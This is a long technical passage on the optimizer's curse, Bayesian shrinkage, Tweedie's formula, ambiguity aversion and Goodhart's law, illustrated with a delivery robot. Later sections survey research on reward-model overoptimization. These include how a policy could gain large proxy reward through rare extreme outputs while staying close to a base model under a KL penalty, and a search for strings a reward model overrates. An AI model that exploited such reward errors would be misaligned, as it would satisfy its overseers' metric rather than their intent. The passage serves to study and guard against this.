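The sum measures how widely the estimates spread. Errors alone produce some spread, so k̂ is large only if the estimates spread much more than errors alone would make them. Suppose the robot's estimates for seven routes are 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50, with a typical error of 10. The average is 30 and the squared distances from it add up to 1,050, so k̂ = 1 − 400/1,050, or about 0.62. The forecast for the best-looking route falls from 50 to about 42.

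With four or more options, this lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. It may not lower the error for every option, so a route that really is exceptional may get a worse forecast than before.

Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron has used to correct selection bias, doesn't assume that the true values follow a normal distribution. It requires only normal errors. If p(V) is the density of the estimates, meaning how thickly they cluster around each value V, then

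$$E[\mu\mid V]=V+\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dV}\log p(V)$$

Where the density is falling, there are more actions a little below V than a little above it. An estimate of V is more likely to come from a worse action with a lucky error than from a better action with an unlucky one, so the formula lowers it. If the true values follow a normal distribution, the slope of log p(V) is −(V − m)/(τ² + σ²), and the formula reduces to m + k(V − m).

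Geneticists use the formula because they test huge numbers of variants for a link with a disease. *The projack*, a paper on such studies, notes that the winner's curse can be extreme when the significance threshold has to allow for thousands or even millions of tests. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how researchers apply the formula without specifying a prior, by sorting the estimates into bins of equal width and estimating log p(V) from them. The slope is hard to estimate for the winner because it sits at the edge of the distribution, where there are few other estimates.

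All of these methods assume that the options are similar enough to pool. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, warn that shrinkage toward a common average is likely to give erratic and even misleading results when the groups differ significantly. A robot that pooled its gravel routes with its dirt routes would shrink the gravel estimates toward an average that poorly represents gravel routes.

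Mudd and colleagues try to make shrinkage less dependent on the choice of prior. Their hybrid method gives each experiment its own prior variance, λ_iτ², so that

$$k_i=\frac{\lambda_i\tau^2}{\lambda_i\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}$$

The method estimates a λ_i for each result from the data. A result far outside the expected range gets a larger λ_i, so it shrinks less toward the prior mean. Setting every λ_i to 1 gives ordinary shrinkage, called global shrinkage.

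They compared three methods on 167 real experiments that the company had run a second time:

| Method | Mean absolute error (× 1,000) | Share of 90% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 1.280 | 92% |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Global shrinkage reduced the error by about 12 percent and hybrid shrinkage by about 21 percent. This is decent evidence that shrinkage improves forecasts in practice, though it comes from one company, and the paper gives no margins of error for the differences. The raw intervals were right slightly more often than they should have been, so selection can't have distorted this set of experiments very badly. In simulations, global shrinkage did best when its prior was right. The hybrid method did better when the prior had the wrong mean or tails that were too thin, or when the company had also selected on a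 second outcome that the analysis ignored.

### From actions to reward functions

So far the agent has corrected its estimate for each action separately. An agent that is unsure of its reward function can instead correct the reward function once and then plan as usual.

Suppose the reward is linear in features, meaning that it is a weighted sum of things the agent can count. For the delivery robot, these are deliveries and metres of dirt, grass and gravel. Write w for the list of weights and Φ(π) for the totals that the robot expects to run up under a plan π. The plan's expected return is w·Φ(π), each weight times its total, added up. The totals depend on the plan and the layout of the campus but not on what Alice wants. Averaging over the robot's posterior for w therefore gives

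$$E[\,w\cdot\Phi(\pi)\,]=E[w]\cdot\Phi(\pi)$$

The plan with the highest expected return is the one that is best under the average weights. Linear features keep the notation short, but the result doesn't depend on them. A return is a sum of rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the robot can always replace the uncertain reward in each state with its mean.

Suppose the robot is 70 percent sure that Alice would deduct 1 point per metre of gravel and 30 percent sure that she would deduct 5. The mean deduction is 2.2 points per metre, so the gravel route, with 20 metres of dirt and 20 of gravel, is worth 100 − 20 − 44 = 36. Averaging the route's value under each reward function gives the same answer, since 70 percent of 60 plus 30 percent of −20 is 36. If the proxy is right about dirt, the dirt route is worth 40, so the robot takes it. If the robot were 80 percent sure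 of the 1-point deduction, the gravel route would be worth 44 and the robot would take that instead, despite a one-in-five chance of scoring −20.

The robot could also have reached 2.2 by shrinkage. If crossing surfaces that Alice never tested usually lowers her reward by 3 points a metre, the proxy deducts 1, and k is 0.4, the posterior mean penalty is 3 + 0.4 × (1 − 3) = 2.2 points a metre. Every route across the gravel then gets the same correction per metre, which is right because they all share the same error. The robot can search a million routes with the corrected function without expecting to be disappointed, because its choice depends only on the proxy, which it has already conditioned on.

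An agent that maximizes expected return over a fixed posterior acts exactly as if it were certain that the true reward was the posterior mean. Its uncertainty affects its actions only through that mean.

The word "fixed" is essential here. If the robot could ask Alice about gravel before choosing, it would take the gravel route for a reward of 60 when she approved and the dirt route for 40 when she didn't. Its average reward would be 54, compared with 40 for the best plan without asking. A robot that replaced its uncertainty with the mean reward at the start would assign no value to asking.

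### Corrections without a prior

Someone who doesn't trust any prior can still correct the forecast with a parametric bootstrap. Gelman describes this remedy and a Bayesian one, both from his 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu. A full evaluation of a decision tree requires large samples or long computations, so they evaluated a random sample and drew conclusions about the whole tree. Their Bayesian remedy is a hierarchical model, which Smith and Winkler also use. In the parametric bootstrap, the analyst treats the fitted model as the truth, simulates new data from it, and repeats the whole procedure of estimating and choosing. She knows the true values in the simulation, so she can measure how far the procedure overshoots and subtract that amount from the real forecast.

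Sample splitting, which chooses with one half of the data and evaluates with the other, also corrects only the forecast. It can make the choice a little worse, because the choice is based on less data. Bastani and colleagues note that the most effective version uses four separate samples: one each for training the model that guides the choice, making the choice, training the model that evaluates it, and doing the evaluation. Much of the recent work on corrections tries to avoid needing so many samples but, like sample splitting, mostly relies on unbiased estimates.

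Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, applies the same idea to an agent that learns by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the highest estimate among the possible next actions. Taking the highest estimate causes the optimizer's curse, and the inflated value then feeds into the agent's estimates for earlier actions. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, learned from different experience, and uses one to pick the next action and the other to score it.

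Scoring the chosen option with independent estimates changes only the forecast at a single choice, but over several steps it can change what the agent does. Suppose a robot can finish now for 5 points or enter a courtyard with ten exits, each worth 4. If its estimates for the exits have a typical error of 1, the highest estimate averages 5.54, and a robot that relies on that estimate will often enter the courtyard. An independent estimate of the chosen exit averages 4, which correctly makes finishing now look better. The method doesn't help with errors in the proxy itself, because both sets of estimates are learned from the same rewards.

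Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, calculate the bias and subtract it. Their method generalizes Akaike's information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models while correcting for flexible models' tendency to overfit. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeats sample splitting with different splits. With a few large batches, cross-validation is too pessimistic, because each decision uses less data than the real one will. Leaving out one observation at a time avoids this but requires solving a new optimization problem for each observation. Their criterion requires solving only one such problem, but it also requires analytical knowledge of the decision rule.

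The criterion corrects a forecast, and an analyst can use the corrected forecasts to choose between decision rules. Iyengar and colleagues tested this on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations and a setting, ρ, that controls how cautious the portfolio is. The uncorrected estimate understated the portfolios' costs, and cross-validation with five batches overstated them. The criterion's estimates were close enough to the true costs to identify the best setting, ρ = 1.

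Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, argue that correcting the evaluation of an ineffective learned policy doesn't produce a better one, so they change how the policy is chosen. Their algorithm looks for policies that trade off the expected improvement against its z-score, the improvement divided by its standard error. The analyst estimates the improvement from past cases in which people received the treatment the new policy would have given them. A policy that departs sharply from past practice has few such cases, so its estimate is noisy.

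The policy with the highest expected z-score therefore stays close to existing practice and makes a small improvement with high confidence. Increasing the expected improvement beyond that point lowers its statistical significance. These policies assign treatments by probability, and they stay near the old probabilities for people whose outcomes are very noisy. In the simulations, the method found improvements that passed a significance test where ordinary optimization failed.

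This makes the policy more cautious than shrinkage would, and for a different reason. An agent that shrinks its estimates maximizes expected value under its own prior, but a policy with a high z-score may give up much of that value to make the improvement easier to demonstrate. A hospital that has to convince a regulator might accept that loss, but an agent that only wants the best expected result has no reason to.

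## When does shrinkage change the chosen action?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected that the optimizer's curse is a problem for forecasts but not for decisions. In the standard setting, correcting for the curse lowers the estimated value of the chosen action without changing which action is chosen. On this view, the curse is a fair criticism of people who announce how much good their favorite option will do, but not of people who use expected values only to pick that option.

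The objection is right when all the options share one prior and one reliability. Every posterior mean is then m + k(V − m) with the same m and the same k, so for any two options

$$\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2 = k\,(V_1-V_2)$$

Since k is positive, the option with the higher estimate also has the higher posterior mean. A robot with k = 0.8 and a robot with k = 0.01 take the same route and differ only in what they expect from it. The errors don't have to be equally large, because k depends on the ratio of σ² to τ². If one kind of option has errors twice as large as another's and true values twice as spread out around the same mean, the ranking stays the same.

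Someone replied to Shah that we often have more robust evidence about some options than about others, and that a correct Bayesian treatment then favors those options. Shah agreed. So whether the curse affects the choice depends on whether the available options differ in how robust their evidence is.

### Symmetric errors

Stuart Armstrong reaches a conclusion like Shah's from a different starting point in *All I know is Goodhart*. He treats the true reward and the proxy as functions that give a number to each possible history of the world, and he calls the difference between them W, so that μ = V + W. The agent knows V and has a probability distribution over W. Suppose this distribution is symmetric, so that any error W is exactly as likely as its opposite, −W. Then the errors cancel, and for any policy π

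$$E[\mu(\pi)] = V(\pi)+E[W(\pi)] = V(\pi)$$

The agent maximizes the proxy, however large the errors might be.

This is consistent with the gravel yard, where the robot lowered an estimate of 60 to 36 although its errors also averaged zero. Those errors averaged zero for a given true value, so the estimates scatter evenly around what the route is worth, whereas Armstrong's average zero for a given proxy value, which means the true values scatter evenly around the estimate. The posterior mean is then V, k is 1, and there is no curse to correct. A robot that knows routes average 30 can't believe that the true value is scattered evenly around an estimate of 60. It should think 40 more likely than 80, since both would require an error of 20 points and 40 is more common among routes.

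Armstrong doesn't think symmetry is realistic either. In his example, a factory is meant to make nails, but the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximizes the proxy will produce vast amounts of metal and few nails. If the proxy's error had the opposite sign, the true reward would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, and nobody would propose that as the factory's real goal.

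He turns this into a restriction on W. Write π₀ for some default policy and π_V for the policy that maximizes the proxy. If we believe that maximizing the proxy would be worse than the default, then μ(π₀) > μ(π_V), and replacing μ with V + W gives

$$W(\pi_0)-W(\pi_V) \;>\; V(\pi_V)-V(\pi_0)\;\ge\;0$$

The right-hand side can't be negative because π_V scores highest on the proxy. If an error satisfies this condition, the same error with its sign reversed does not. The belief therefore rules out some errors but not their opposites, so the average of the remaining errors, W′, is generally not zero. The agent now maximizes V + W′. The restriction is tighter for more powerful agents because they can push the proxy higher.

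This restriction is still weak because, as one commenter pointed out, it concerns only the policy π_V. The agent can look for a very different policy that also scores high on the proxy, and it has learned nothing to suggest that this other policy is bad. Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information is of limited use.

Another commenter gave an example in which the true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is x. At the start x is 2 and y is 10, so the true reward is 22. Raising x to 10 increases the true reward to 30. But x and y draw on the same resources and can't exceed 20 in total, so raising x to 20 reduces y to 0 and the true reward to 20. An agent that knew only that its proxy left out one good thing would not know when to stop. It would also need beliefs about what the proxy leaves out and how optimizing the proxy affects it.

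### Unequal reliability

Suppose two options share a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent has studied option A closely and knows little about option B.

| Option | V | σ² | k | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An agent that takes its estimates literally picks B, and one that shrinks them picks A. Option B would need an estimate of 8 to draw level. More generally, B loses despite its higher estimate whenever

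$$k_B(V_B-m) < k_A(V_A-m)$$

If the estimates were −2 and −3 instead, the posterior means would be −1.6 and −0.6, and the shrinking agent would prefer B, the option it knows less about.

The literal agent does worse when there are more options of each kind. Suppose the menu has fifteen options like A and fifteen like B, all drawn from the same prior. The highest of fifteen normal draws is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The estimates have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, for the A options and √5, or about 2.24, for the B options. So the best-looking A option has an average estimate of 1.94 and an average true value of 1.55, while the best-looking B option has an average estimate of 3.88 and an average true value of 0.78. The literal agent will choose a B option about nine times in ten, even though the best-looking B option is worth, on average, half as much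 as the best-looking A option.

Both kinds of option are equally good on average here. The agent chooses A options because it can tell the good ones from the bad ones.

### A default of known value

Even if every route is equally reliable, shrinkage can change the choice when there is an alternative whose value is known. Suppose Alice can hand the parcel to a courier, which she knows is worth exactly 32 points. The robot's three routes have estimates of 40, 34 and 28, with m = 20 and k = 0.5, so their posterior means are 30, 27 and 24. The routes stay in the same order, but the courier is now better than all of them.

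A known default is an option with no error, so its k is 1 and it doesn't shrink. If its value is d, the agent should leave it only for an option with

$$V > m+\frac{d-m}{k}$$

If the courier is worth 32, a route needs an estimate above 44 to beat it. If the estimates were less reliable and k were 0.2, the threshold would rise to 80. With the original k but a courier worth 10, less than the average route, the threshold would be 0. The robot should prefer even a route with an estimate of 5 to that courier, because the estimate is probably too low. So shrinkage favors the default when the default is better than a typical option, and counts against it when it is worse.

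Shrinkage can change the decision when one option is to do nothing. A company that tests changes to a product, for example, can always keep the product as it is. If most changes have no effect or do a little harm, the best-looking change may not be worth launching, even though it is still the best of those tested.

### Many noisy options against one good one

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, imagines a raffle whose winner may take one prize. One is a book worth 10, which the winner can judge with a typical error of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, and the winner's typical error in judging each widget is 4.

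With a single widget, the choice is easy. With n widgets, the highest estimate averages 1 + 4c_n, where c_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This average reaches 10, the value of the book, when c_n is 2.25, which takes about 50 widgets. Someone who trusts their estimates will then choose a widget roughly half the time. The highest estimate averages about 14 with 1,000 widgets and about 20 with a million, even though the book's value and the person's judgment of any single prize haven't changed.

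Suppose the winner initially believes that prizes average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Then k is 0.9 for the book and 0.36 for a widget. An estimate of 10 for the book shrinks to 9.1. To beat that, a widget needs an estimate of 23.5, which is more than five and a half standard deviations too high. The winner would need about 75 million widgets to have an even chance of one such error.

Looking at the widgets as a group helps further. Their estimates vary by about 4, as much as errors alone would produce. Someone who learned a separate prior for widgets from these estimates would conclude that all widgets are worth about the same, and would hardly care which one had the highest estimate.

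Turner introduced the raffle to dispute how far the worry extends. He argues that if an agent can see that picking the top-rated of a huge number of plans selects for its own mistakes, it can decide not to choose that way. That is sensible for an agent that can't correct its estimates, but an agent with accurate posterior means doesn't need to limit its search. Extra options can't lower its expected result, because it can reject the bad ones.

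### Errors that options share

Shrinking each estimate separately can also change the choice when it shouldn't. In *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, Paul Christiano describes a case of wasted information. Two analysts each study a different project that does good by cutting carbon emissions. Each analyst estimates the tonnes saved and multiplies that by their own estimate of how much good saving a tonne does. Both products are unbiased, and the analysts choose the project with the higher one.

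But a tonne does the same good in either project, so the better project is the one that saves more tonnes. Suppose the first saves 110 tonnes and the second 100, and both analysts have measured this exactly. Comparing the tonnes would then always identify the better project. If they instead compare the projects' estimated values, and each analyst is off by about 30 percent on the value of a tonne, independently of the other, they will choose the better project only about 59 percent of the time.

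Shrinkage can make this worse. Suppose both analysts estimate the value of a tonne at 1, starting from a prior mean of 0.5. The first spent an afternoon on the estimate and has k = 0.5, while the second spent a year and has k = 0.8. Shrunk separately, their values per tonne are 0.75 and 0.9, so the first project scores 82.5 and the second 90. The pair choose the second project because its analyst was more careful, although the first certainly saves more tonnes. They should pool what they know about the value of a tonne and use the same figure for both projects.

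The normal case gives a formula for how much better a comparison can be. Suppose two options have independent true values with the same prior, and their estimates have the same error variance, but the errors have a correlation of ρ. Part of the error cancels when the agent subtracts one estimate from the other, so the difference between them shrinks only by the factor

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}$$

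With τ² = 100, σ² = 400 and ρ = 0.95, the shrinkage factor is k = 0.2 for a single estimate but 0.83 for the difference between two estimates. The agent can therefore be fairly sure which option is better while knowing very little about how good either one is.

Christiano agrees that the analysts would have solved their problem by updating on each other's work, but in practice two estimates rarely contain exactly the same step. A health project and an education project may have no step in common and still depend on many of the same uncertainties about a society. Only an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs could work out every such link.

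Having one person make both estimates doesn't help much either. Christiano finds that he gets different answers when he estimates the same thing twice, and that his separate estimates of two quantities rarely add up to his estimate of their sum. A commenter cited an experiment by Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people the same trivia question again three weeks later. Averaging one person's two answers improved accuracy a third as much as averaging two people's answers, so part of a person's error changes from one estimate to the next.

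An agent that computes every plan's value from one proxy reward avoids part of this problem, because proxy errors that affect every plan equally cancel when it compares them. Errors that arise separately in each plan's rough calculation don't cancel, so it helps to evaluate rival plans with the same assumptions and simulated conditions.

### When a higher estimate means a lower value

When the errors are normal, raising an option's estimate always raises its posterior mean. This can fail when extreme errors are common enough, and shrinkage can then change the choice even between options with the same prior and error distribution.

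The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle, but its density falls only as 1/(1 + x²), so extreme errors aren't very rare. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the posterior mean for normal errors with variance 1 and for standard Cauchy errors.

| Estimate V | Posterior mean, normal errors | Posterior mean, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
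| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.26 |

With Cauchy errors, the posterior mean peaks at about 0.75 for an estimate near 2.5, then falls as the estimate increases. An agent choosing between an option estimated at 2 and one estimated at 8 should therefore choose the option estimated at 2.

An estimate of 8 could come from a true value near 8 with little error, or from a true value near 0 with an error near 8. Under the prior, a true value of 8 is e^(−32) times as likely as a true value of 0, or about one part in a hundred trillion, while an error of 8 is 1/65 as likely as no error. The agent can therefore be practically certain that the error is large. An estimate with a large error provides almost no information about the option, so the agent returns to its prior belief.

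One can also get this from a mirror image of Tweedie's formula. That formula needs normal errors and allows any prior. If instead the prior is normal and the errors have any distribution, then

$$E[\mu\mid V]=m-\tau^2\,\frac{d}{dV}\log p(V)$$

where p(V) is again the density of the estimates. With Cauchy errors, p(V) falls roughly as 1/V² for large V. The slope of its logarithm is then −2/V, and with m = 0 and τ² = 1 the posterior mean is about 2/V. For an estimate of 8 this gives 0.25, close to the exact figure.

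Shrinkage preserves the order of the estimates, whatever the prior, if the logarithm of the error density is concave, meaning that it never curves upward. Normal errors meet this condition, but Cauchy errors don't. Cauchy errors can arise when each option's error is normal but the variance follows a particular distribution across options and the agent can't observe it. An extreme estimate is then a sign that the option's error variance is high.

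Denrell and Liu (2012) found the same effect in a model of success in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In the model, people's performance depends on their ability and on how strongly early results reinforce later ones, as when a song gets more airplay because it is already a hit. People differ less in ability than in the strength of this reinforcement. The top performers then tend to be people with early luck and strong reinforcement, and the people just below them have the highest expected ability.

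In a simplified version, half of the players in a game play fifty separate rounds, and the other half play one round whose result counts fifty times. In both groups, half the players have a 60 percent chance of winning a round and half have a 40 percent chance. A player who scores 50 almost certainly played only one round, so the score is evidence from a single round, and the player's expected chance of winning a round is 52 percent. A player who scores 35 must have played fifty separate rounds, and winning 35 of them is strong evidence of the higher chance, so that player's expected chance is almost exactly 60 percent.

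Liu later looked for the pattern among 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 saw their next single reach about 40th to 45th place on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th did best on average with their next single. Chart position is a rough stand-in for ability, but one would expect this drop if the biggest hits depended on luck that doesn't repeat.

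Related work finds the same reversal in other settings. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a big hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) models performance as skill plus noise and shows that the average skill of those who survive selection can first rise and then fall.

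### Which tail is heavier?

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa ask how general this is in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. They model the proxy as the true value plus an independent error, V = μ + X, and optimization as picking at random among the options whose proxy exceeds a threshold t. They then ask what happens to the expected true value as t rises without limit.

The answer depends on the tails, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function. In one theorem, the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, it meets a slightly stronger condition called subexponentiality) and the true value has a tail that is lighter by more than a linear factor:

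$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^{\,p}\,P(\mu>t)}{P(X>t)}=0 \quad\text{for some } p>1$$

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[\mu\mid V\ge t]=E[\mu]$$

In the limit of strong selection, choosing by the proxy gets the agent no more true value than picking an option at random. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart. A little selection still helps, because expected true value rises before it falls back.

The other theorem assumes that the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as it is for normal errors. If the true value has a finite mean and no upper limit, its expectation grows without limit as t rises. Selection also raises the true value if both tails are heavy but the true value's is heavier by the same margin, because high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the true value.

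The reason is that a high total usually comes from the most probable split between value and error, which depends on the tails. Suppose the densities of the value μ and the error X both fall as e^(−x²/2), and the agent requires a total of 10. A split of 5 and 5 has a density proportional to e^(−25), while 10 and 0 has e^(−50), so high scores usually contain a good deal of both value and error. If the densities fall as e^(−√x) instead, the even split has about e^(−4.5) and the 10 and 0 split about e^(−3.2), so each high score is usually nearly all value or nearly all error. The two cases are equally likely if the tails are the same, but if the error has the heavier tail, a high score is nearly always due to error.

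A Bayesian agent that knew the tails of the error distribution would avoid the catastrophe, because it would rank the options by posterior mean and pass over the extreme scores. But an agent that wrongly assumed normal errors would shrink an estimate of 8 to 4 and an estimate of 2 to 1, and would still choose the option estimated at 8.

Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that the assumption that the error is independent of the true value is hard to defend. More complicated plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post objected that proxies usually fail because they work differently in different settings. For example, smiles are a good sign that people are happy unless someone fills the world with smiling dummies, and this kind of error doesn't behave like random noise.

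Light-tailed errors do not ensure that selecting for a high proxy score yields a high true value if the errors depend on the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample in which the true value is standard normal. The proxy has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise, so it is unbiased at every true value. But a very high score nearly always comes from a mediocre option, one with a true value between −1 and 1, because a large error is far more likely than an extraordinary true value. The paper says that the expected true value goes to 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit should be 1, because the mediocre options with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. With either limit, selecting harder on the proxy still leaves the agent with a mediocre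 option.

### A penalty for moving away from the base model

Developers who train language models on learned rewards already guard against extreme scores. They start from a base model and penalize the trained model for moving away from it. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

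The divergence between P and Q is zero if they are the same, and large if P often produces outputs that Q almost never does. Training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this guarantees little if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model. For any target reward and any divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence from the base model. The policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time but very rarely produces an answer with an enormous score.

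Suppose the chance that the base model's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. A score above 10,000 then has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Such scores average 15,000, so a policy that raises their chance to one in a thousand gains about 15 points of average reward while diverging from the base model by only about 0.02. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers gains as much with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112.

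If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a policy of this kind is no better than the base model in the limit, however high its proxy reward. But if both are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow during training. A developer could also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but this has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

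They also checked the tails of two open reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the small model's rewards also looked normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's did. Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also used an optimization method to search for strings that Starling rated highly. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, whereas a heavy tail would allow a large gain with little divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out others with much higher rewards.

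Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that if a language model is trained too hard against a learned reward, its true performance starts to fall. The results above imply that this shouldn't happen when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, and that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to have features that people dislike. In that case, the tails matter less than what the overrated answers have in common, which an agent can't learn from the size of its errors alone.

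## How does ambiguity aversion differ from shrinkage?

Shrinkage and ambiguity aversion can both make an agent pass over an action whose high estimate is unreliable. To tell them apart, we need to know what an ambiguity-averse agent computes. Economists mostly use two models of ambiguity aversion, the worst-case rule and the smooth model.

### The worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, describe an agent that has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. It works out an action's expected value under each distribution in the set and keeps the lowest:

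$$\text{score}=\min_{P\in C}E_P[\mu]$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest score, which is why economists call the rule "maxmin".

With a 30 percent chance that stones jam the wheels, the gravel route was worth 36 on average. If the robot knows only that the chance is between 20 and 40 percent, the route's expected value ranges from 44 to 28, so the worst-case rule scores it at 28. If the robot couldn't rule out any chance from 0 to 100 percent, the route would score −20. If it knew the chance was exactly 30 percent, the rule would be the same as maximizing expected value.

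Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about an agent's choices. Most of these are standard, such as the assumption that the agent can rank any two actions. Two of them separate the rule from expected utility:

- **Certainty-independence.** If the agent prefers one action to another, it still does when a lottery with known odds might replace either action with the same sure outcome. Expected utility theory requires this for uncertain replacements too.
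- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two actions, it likes a lottery between them at least as much as either one. The lottery can be better because one action may do well where the other does badly.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent meets all the assumptions exactly when it follows the worst-case rule for some set of distributions.

### The smooth model

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) gives the agent a probability for each hypothesis. In the robot's case, each hypothesis is a possible reward function, and μ is an action's expected value under that function. The agent applies a function φ to each μ and ranks actions by the probability-weighted average, E[φ(μ)].

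If φ is a straight line, the agent ranks actions by expected value. If φ is concave, a gain under one hypothesis counts for less than an equal loss under another, so the agent prefers actions whose value depends less on which hypothesis is true. A square-root utility function models risk aversion about money in the same way. The full model has a separate utility function for risks with known odds, so an agent can dislike ambiguity without disliking risk. The robot doesn't need that function because it is risk-neutral in its reward.

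The exponential function φ(μ) = −e^(−θμ)/θ gives constant ambiguity aversion, where adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The number θ measures how strong the aversion is. If the agent's posterior for μ is normal with mean μ̂ and variance s², then

$$E\left[e^{-\theta\mu}\right]=e^{-\theta\hat\mu+\theta^2s^2/2}$$

The action's score is the sure reward that the agent would consider equally good:

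$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\log E\left[e^{-\theta\mu}\right]=\hat\mu-\frac{\theta}{2}s^2$$

The agent therefore starts with the posterior mean, which already includes shrinkage, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the posterior variance s² = kσ². This result is exact when the posterior is normal and φ is exponential. *Alpha as Ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, 2013) derives a more general approximation for the smooth model by extending the Arrow–Pratt approximation, which economists use to estimate how much a risk lowers a gamble's value to a risk-averse person.

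As θ grows, the score falls toward the action's value under the least favorable hypothesis, so Klibanoff and colleagues treat the worst-case rule as an extreme case of their model, with infinite ambiguity aversion. A normal posterior has no lowest value, so an agent using the worst-case rule has to cut the posterior off somewhere, for example two standard deviations below the mean.

They also object that the worst-case rule mixes beliefs with attitudes. A robot that puts the chance of jamming between 20 and 40 percent might know less than a robot that puts it at 30 percent, or it might know just as much and be more cautious. If the set contains only beliefs, every agent that follows the rule is as averse to ambiguity as it could be. In the smooth model, Alice can change θ without changing what the robot believes.

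### Why can't one choice tell them apart?

Shrinkage lowers an estimate by

$$V-\hat\mu=(1-k)(V-m)=\frac{\sigma^2\,(V-m)}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the estimate is above the prior mean, this discount grows with the error variance, as a penalty for uncertainty would. In the gravel yard, the discount was 24 points for gravel and 2 for dirt. Suppose a second robot has no prior and penalizes unreliable estimates by subtracting 0.015 points for each unit of error variance.

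| Route | V | Shrinking robot | Penalizing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 40 | 38 | 38.5 |
| Lawn | 20 | 22 | 18.5 |
| Gravel | 60 | 36 | 36 |

Both robots take the dirt route and give the top two routes almost the same scores. Their scores differ for the lawn route, which is below the prior mean, but neither robot takes it, so Alice wouldn't notice the difference by watching them.

For any single estimate V above the prior mean m, a penalty of (V − m)/(τ² + σ²) per unit of error variance gives the same score as shrinkage. But this penalty depends on V, so a penalty that matches shrinkage for one estimate will usually fail to match it for another.

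Ambiguity aversion and shrinkage can lead an investor to the same portfolio. Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, model an ambiguity-averse investor who puts a confidence interval around the estimated returns and plans for the worst returns inside it. They prove that in one special case this investor's portfolio blends two others, one that balances estimated return against variance and one that minimizes variance. An investor who shrinks the estimated returns toward a common average also holds a blend of those two.

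But the match doesn't hold for every kind of uncertainty. A Bayesian investor who cares about mean and variance chooses a portfolio with the highest expected return for its variance, according to the investor's own predictive distribution. Zhenyu Wang (2005), in *A shrinkage approach to model uncertainty and asset allocation*, studied investors averse to uncertainty about the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of asset returns. He found that they hold a portfolio that doesn't meet this condition under any predictive distribution, so averaging over beliefs can't explain their choice.

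### When both options look bad

This example uses options A and B from the previous section with new estimates. The precise option has an error variance of 0.25 and k = 0.8, and the noisy one has an error variance of 4 and k = 0.2. The prior mean is 0.

If both estimates are −1, the posterior means are −0.8 for the precise option and −0.2 for the noisy one, so an agent that shrinks its estimates chooses the noisy option.

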